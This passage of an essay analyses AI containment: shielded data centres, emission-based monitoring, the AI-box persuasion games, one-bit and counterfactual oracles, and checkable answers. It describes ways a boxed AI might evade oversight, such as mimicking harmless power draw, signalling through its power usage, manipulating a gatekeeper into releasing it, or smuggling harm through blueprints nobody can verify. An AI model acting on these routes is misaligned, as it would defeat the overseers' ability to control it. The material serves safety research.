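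Thiergart and colleagues have a partial answer to Adler. Their isolated network can extend to a secure office in San Francisco, so researchers wouldn't have to live beside the processors. The office would need the same shielding and guards as the data centre, and everyone working there would be inside the AI's box. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that protecting research secrets against the strongest states could require intensive vetting and restrictions on staff travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government support.

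The physical materials are cheap by comparison. MIRI estimates $35,000 to $150,000 for the shielding, filters, jammers and sensors around eight racks, or up to about 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and a design that nobody has built, and it excludes the cost of guards. Dismantling ten racks for inspection could also destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. MIRI's design is meant for existing data centres, whereas *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start. Both can be right, since metal sheets are easier to add later than secure processors.

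*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models an AI box on the layered defences of a nuclear power plant and collects more than 50 containment measures. Turchin thought that together they had a fairly good chance of holding a human-level AI, but probably not a superintelligence. He also recommended using the AI as rarely as possible. If each use carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding one over 1,000 uses would be about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant, which would not be true of an AI that learned from each attempt. Layers also multiply the protection only if they fail independently, and a power cut or one bribed guard could disable several at once.

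### Using emissions to watch the machine

Overseers can use the same emissions that worry builders to learn what a machine is doing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and other proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements start with network traffic. In that paper, devices on the cables record the traffic, and the owner keeps the records secret but gives inspectors a signed fingerprint of each one. Inspectors later pick records at random for a secure check. The owner can't alter a record undetected, because its fingerprint would change. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds supporting checks, including accounting for the machine's resources and wiping its memory.

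A power meter could detect computation that doesn't use the network. Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts and inspectors can predict its power use from the declared jobs to within 5 per cent. A hidden job could then average up to about half a megawatt without being noticed, which is enough to run several hundred AI processors. Changes in power draw over time give further clues, such as the swings of a large training run. But different jobs can draw the same power, and a program that controls its own workload could imitate the power draw of a harmless one.

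Measures that make a computer's power draw less informative also make it harder to monitor, at least if the meter is outside the building. A sensor between the computer and its filter avoids this conflict because it measures the full variation, while anyone further along the cable can measure only what the filter lets through. MIRI likewise suggests placing its radio sensors inside the shielding, close to where a covert signal would start.

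A sensor inside the box is also a receiver, which the AI might otherwise lack. Layzell's oscilloscope became part of the circuit it was meant to measure. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that an AI could send a message to its researchers or to distant third parties by shaping its power-usage graph. Overseers could limit this by having simple, separate hardware compare the readings with fixed thresholds and show the staff only an alarm. The AI could still choose whether and when to set off the alarm.

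## Why output that people act on is itself an effector

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book, that containment would fail even if engineers sealed the room so that nothing left it except what the operator reads on the screen. Their argument doesn't depend on any claim about physics.

### Alice as the AI's hands

The AI under a dozen metres of concrete can't hurt anyone, but it can't cure cancer or invent anything either, because nobody will read its answers. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "safe, but useless". So its builders let it talk to one person, Alice, and hope to get new technology through her. They need the AI because people can't design this technology themselves, so Alice will have to order parts, run programs and assemble devices without fully understanding what they are for. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Alice then serves as the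 AI's arms and legs.

A person who acts on an AI's output serves as its effector. If Alice builds a machine because of an answer she read, the answer has changed the world as much as if a robot arm had built the same machine. Alice can refuse, which a robot arm can't, but that protects people only if she can tell a harmful instruction from a useful one. She often can't when she doesn't understand the device she is being told to build.

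Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever AI could probably talk its keeper into letting it out, but they say their argument is more general than that, though people often confuse the two. Even if Alice could never be bribed, charmed or frightened into opening the door, the machine she builds could do something she doesn't know about. The two dangers also call for different defences. A second guard might stop Alice from giving in to persuasion, but wouldn't help much with a blueprint that neither of them can understand.

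People do act on what AIs write. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and users who demanded the return of GPT-4o after OpenAI switched it off. Neither model was confined or trying to produce these results, so the cases are weak evidence about whether a confined AI could steer one careful reader towards a goal it had chosen.

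### The AI-box role-plays

The evidence usually cited for the persuasion claim is a series of role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. He had met people who were sure they could say no to a boxed AI, whatever it told them. He proposed a test in a private chat channel, where he would play the AI and the other person the gatekeeper. They had to talk for at least two hours, and he would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. According to Yudkowsky, he played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20.

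He persuaded both of them to let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won only one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on AIs that only answer questions, gives his total as three wins in five. Even if the five games were independent trials with the same chance of success, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

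People other than Yudkowsky have also played the AI box experiment. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. He got out in some but not all of them. Babcock and colleagues say that others have replicated Yudkowsky's result. One player, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, attributes winning to emotional trickery tailored to the opponent and doubts that any easy method works on everyone.

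Yudkowsky rightly describes his own results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". His rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to prevent onlookers from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the argument would have worked on a trained guard, or whether it exploited something about the game. The players were not a random sample of people. Even in the games for higher stakes, they risked far less by letting the AI out than a real gatekeeper would.

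The rules he wrote after the second game favour the AI player in some ways. The gatekeeper can't end the conversation early or consult friends, and if the gatekeeper tests a supposed cancer cure, the AI player decides the result. Staff at a real laboratory could stop the conversation, consult colleagues and run their own tests. But a human played the AI and usually had only a few hours, while a machine much better at persuasion might have months. The games make it hard to claim that text alone could never persuade a committed person, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real AI would succeed.

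They also leave out Alice. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the AI's blueprint for a manufacturing device has not lost, even though a real AI could use the device to escape. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a dangerous gift would count as a win for the AI player and a third person would judge the transcript. That would come closer to testing the more general argument.

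### One yes or no a day

The builders could forbid blueprints and use hardware that lets out only a yes or a no. Each answer carries at most one bit, so if the operator asks one question a day, the AI can send at most 365 bits a year, about enough for eight English words. The heat channel, the slowest that Carrara reviewed, would carry that many bits in a day and a half.

At that speed, the AI would need almost 22 years to dictate a 1,000-byte program to Alice. The daily limit is essential. If users could ask a question every second, they could request the program one bit at a time ("Is the next bit a 1?") and have all of it in a little over two hours.

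But a limit on bits isn't a limit on harm. Suppose the staff have agreed to do one thing if the AI answers yes and another if it answers no. Let L(yes) and L(no) be the losses that follow, compared with what the staff would have done without the AI. The worst the AI can do with that answer is

max(L(yes), L(no)),

and the number of bits doesn't appear anywhere in it. If the question is which of two well-tested paints to use on a bridge, the worst case is a slightly worse paint. If the question is whether a radar echo is an incoming missile, a single bit could start a war. "Is it safe to let you out?" also takes a one-bit answer.

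The formula suggests a safety rule that staff should ask only questions for which they could accept the consequences of either answer. The rule works however intelligent the AI is, provided that the staff are right about the consequences. They can probably predict these for a question about paint, but it is much harder when the question is which of two research programmes a government should fund for the next decade.

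Answers that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a question whose 1,024 possible answers require 10 bits to distinguish, and builders who trust only messages of 5 bits or fewer. The builders might ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each AI can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore break a question into parts that people can verify separately, and reward and shut down the first AI before running the second. For the same reason, a single AI that answers many questions must be designed to maximize only its reward for the current one.

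Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to let it out, but they think the restriction would make the AI far less useful and much harder to develop and study.

### Oracles with no reason to manipulate

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives a reason to keep trying, which is that rival political and religious groups would want to build very different values into an AI that acts on its own, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper also warns that even if the oracle never escapes, an economy could come to depend on it so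 heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off.

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the oracle's motive for manipulating its readers. They assume that the box is perfect and, pessimistically, that at least one possible answer would lead to the AI's release, that the AI can work out which answer that is, and that it wants to be released more than anything else. Switching the AI off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate people, but it would also remove its motive to answer correctly.

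Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, uses a small random chance that nobody ever sees the answer. When that happens, an automatic system waits to find out what the correct answer was and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy, such as −(F − o)². Since only hidden answers can earn anything, the oracle gains nothing by writing for an audience. It does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

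They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts influenced investors, so a company that would have earned c without a forecast earned 0.7c + 0.6p if the oracle predicted p. For a company with c equal to 6, the trained oracle predicted 6, which was correct when the forecast stayed hidden. When investors read it, the company earned 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have learned to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its forecasts would always be right, partly because they had influenced investors.

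That is the self-fulfilling prophecy the design avoids. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that people who ask about future risks want the opposite, a prediction they can make false by acting on it. It proposes a version in which the AI plans in an imagined world where nobody reads its answers, so people don't have to throw away real ones.

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can later score. Doctors who ask whether a treatment works get a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when the oracle's answer stays hidden. The design also assumes that the finished AI pursues only the reward from this scoring, which its builders would have to establish separately. A person who acts on the answer is still an effector. If the design works as planned, the oracle has no reason to steer that person toward any particular outcome, but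 the person can still do damage with an accurate answer.

### Using the AI rarely

Turchin advises using a dangerous AI as rarely as possible, which makes limiting the number of questions a safety measure in itself. He argues that some of the largest problems, such as ageing, might need only a limited number of answers from a very powerful AI. He suggests asking it once to write a narrower program that searches for life-extending drugs, then using that program for the rest of the work.

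This counts as one use, just as a yes or a no would, but the answer is a long piece of software that people would run many times, so it is much closer to Alice's blueprint than to the daily bit. It could carry far more risk per use than a short answer to a familiar question. Turchin doesn't claim that rationing would work for every AI. He thinks an oracle far beyond human intelligence would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question.

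### Answers that people can check

Some tasks seem to be exceptions to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that once an AI can affect the world enough to be useful, "you lose the safety in the process". Suppose the operator asks for the prime factors of a large number, listed from smallest to largest. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together and running a quick test for whether each one is prime. Only one list is correct, so the AI can choose whether to give it but cannot choose what it contains.

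Mathematical proofs are nearly as good. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an AI could use its choice among them to hide a message or influence the reader. The operator could pass the proof to a simple checking program that returns only whether it is valid. That reduces the output to one bit, but mathematicians would lose the explanation, which is often what they wanted most. Where answers can be checked, Turchin would also add random noise to the AI's internal workings. This would disrupt complicated escape plans but cause some wrong answers, which people could later discard.

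Checking an answer shows that it is correct, but a correct answer can still be harmful. For example, anyone who had the factors of a number that protects a bank's messages could read those messages. In that case, however, the operator can see the danger in the question before asking it.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes testing a random sample of the AI's answers to questions that take people a long time to solve. Operators choose the sample after the AI has answered, so it can't know which answers they will test. If 1,000 tested answers are all correct, the operators can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.3 per cent of the answers are wrong. At one answer a day, that still allows roughly one wrong answer a year, and one might be enough to cause harm. The method works only for questions that people could eventually have solved themselves.

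An invention is harder to check than a proof or a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people would have to verify that it does what the AI claims and nothing else, and the "nothing else" is hard to verify. A trial can show that a drug shrinks tumours within a year without showing what it does after twenty. A program can pass a thousand tests and still behave differently on an input that nobody tried. In such cases Alice has to trust the AI to the extent that she can't check its work, and there is a trade-off between usefulness and safety.

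It is unclear how many valuable tasks produce output that people can't check. Better methods of checking would reduce the number, as would breaking large problems into parts that people can verify. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest judging advice that has no obvious right answer by funding the research project the oracle recommends along with another chosen at random, then comparing the results. This would test whether the oracle picks successful projects, but not whether it favours those whose success would also help it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to want the inventions anyway, and expect any who limit their AI to tasks that people can check to lose to a more reckless competitor.
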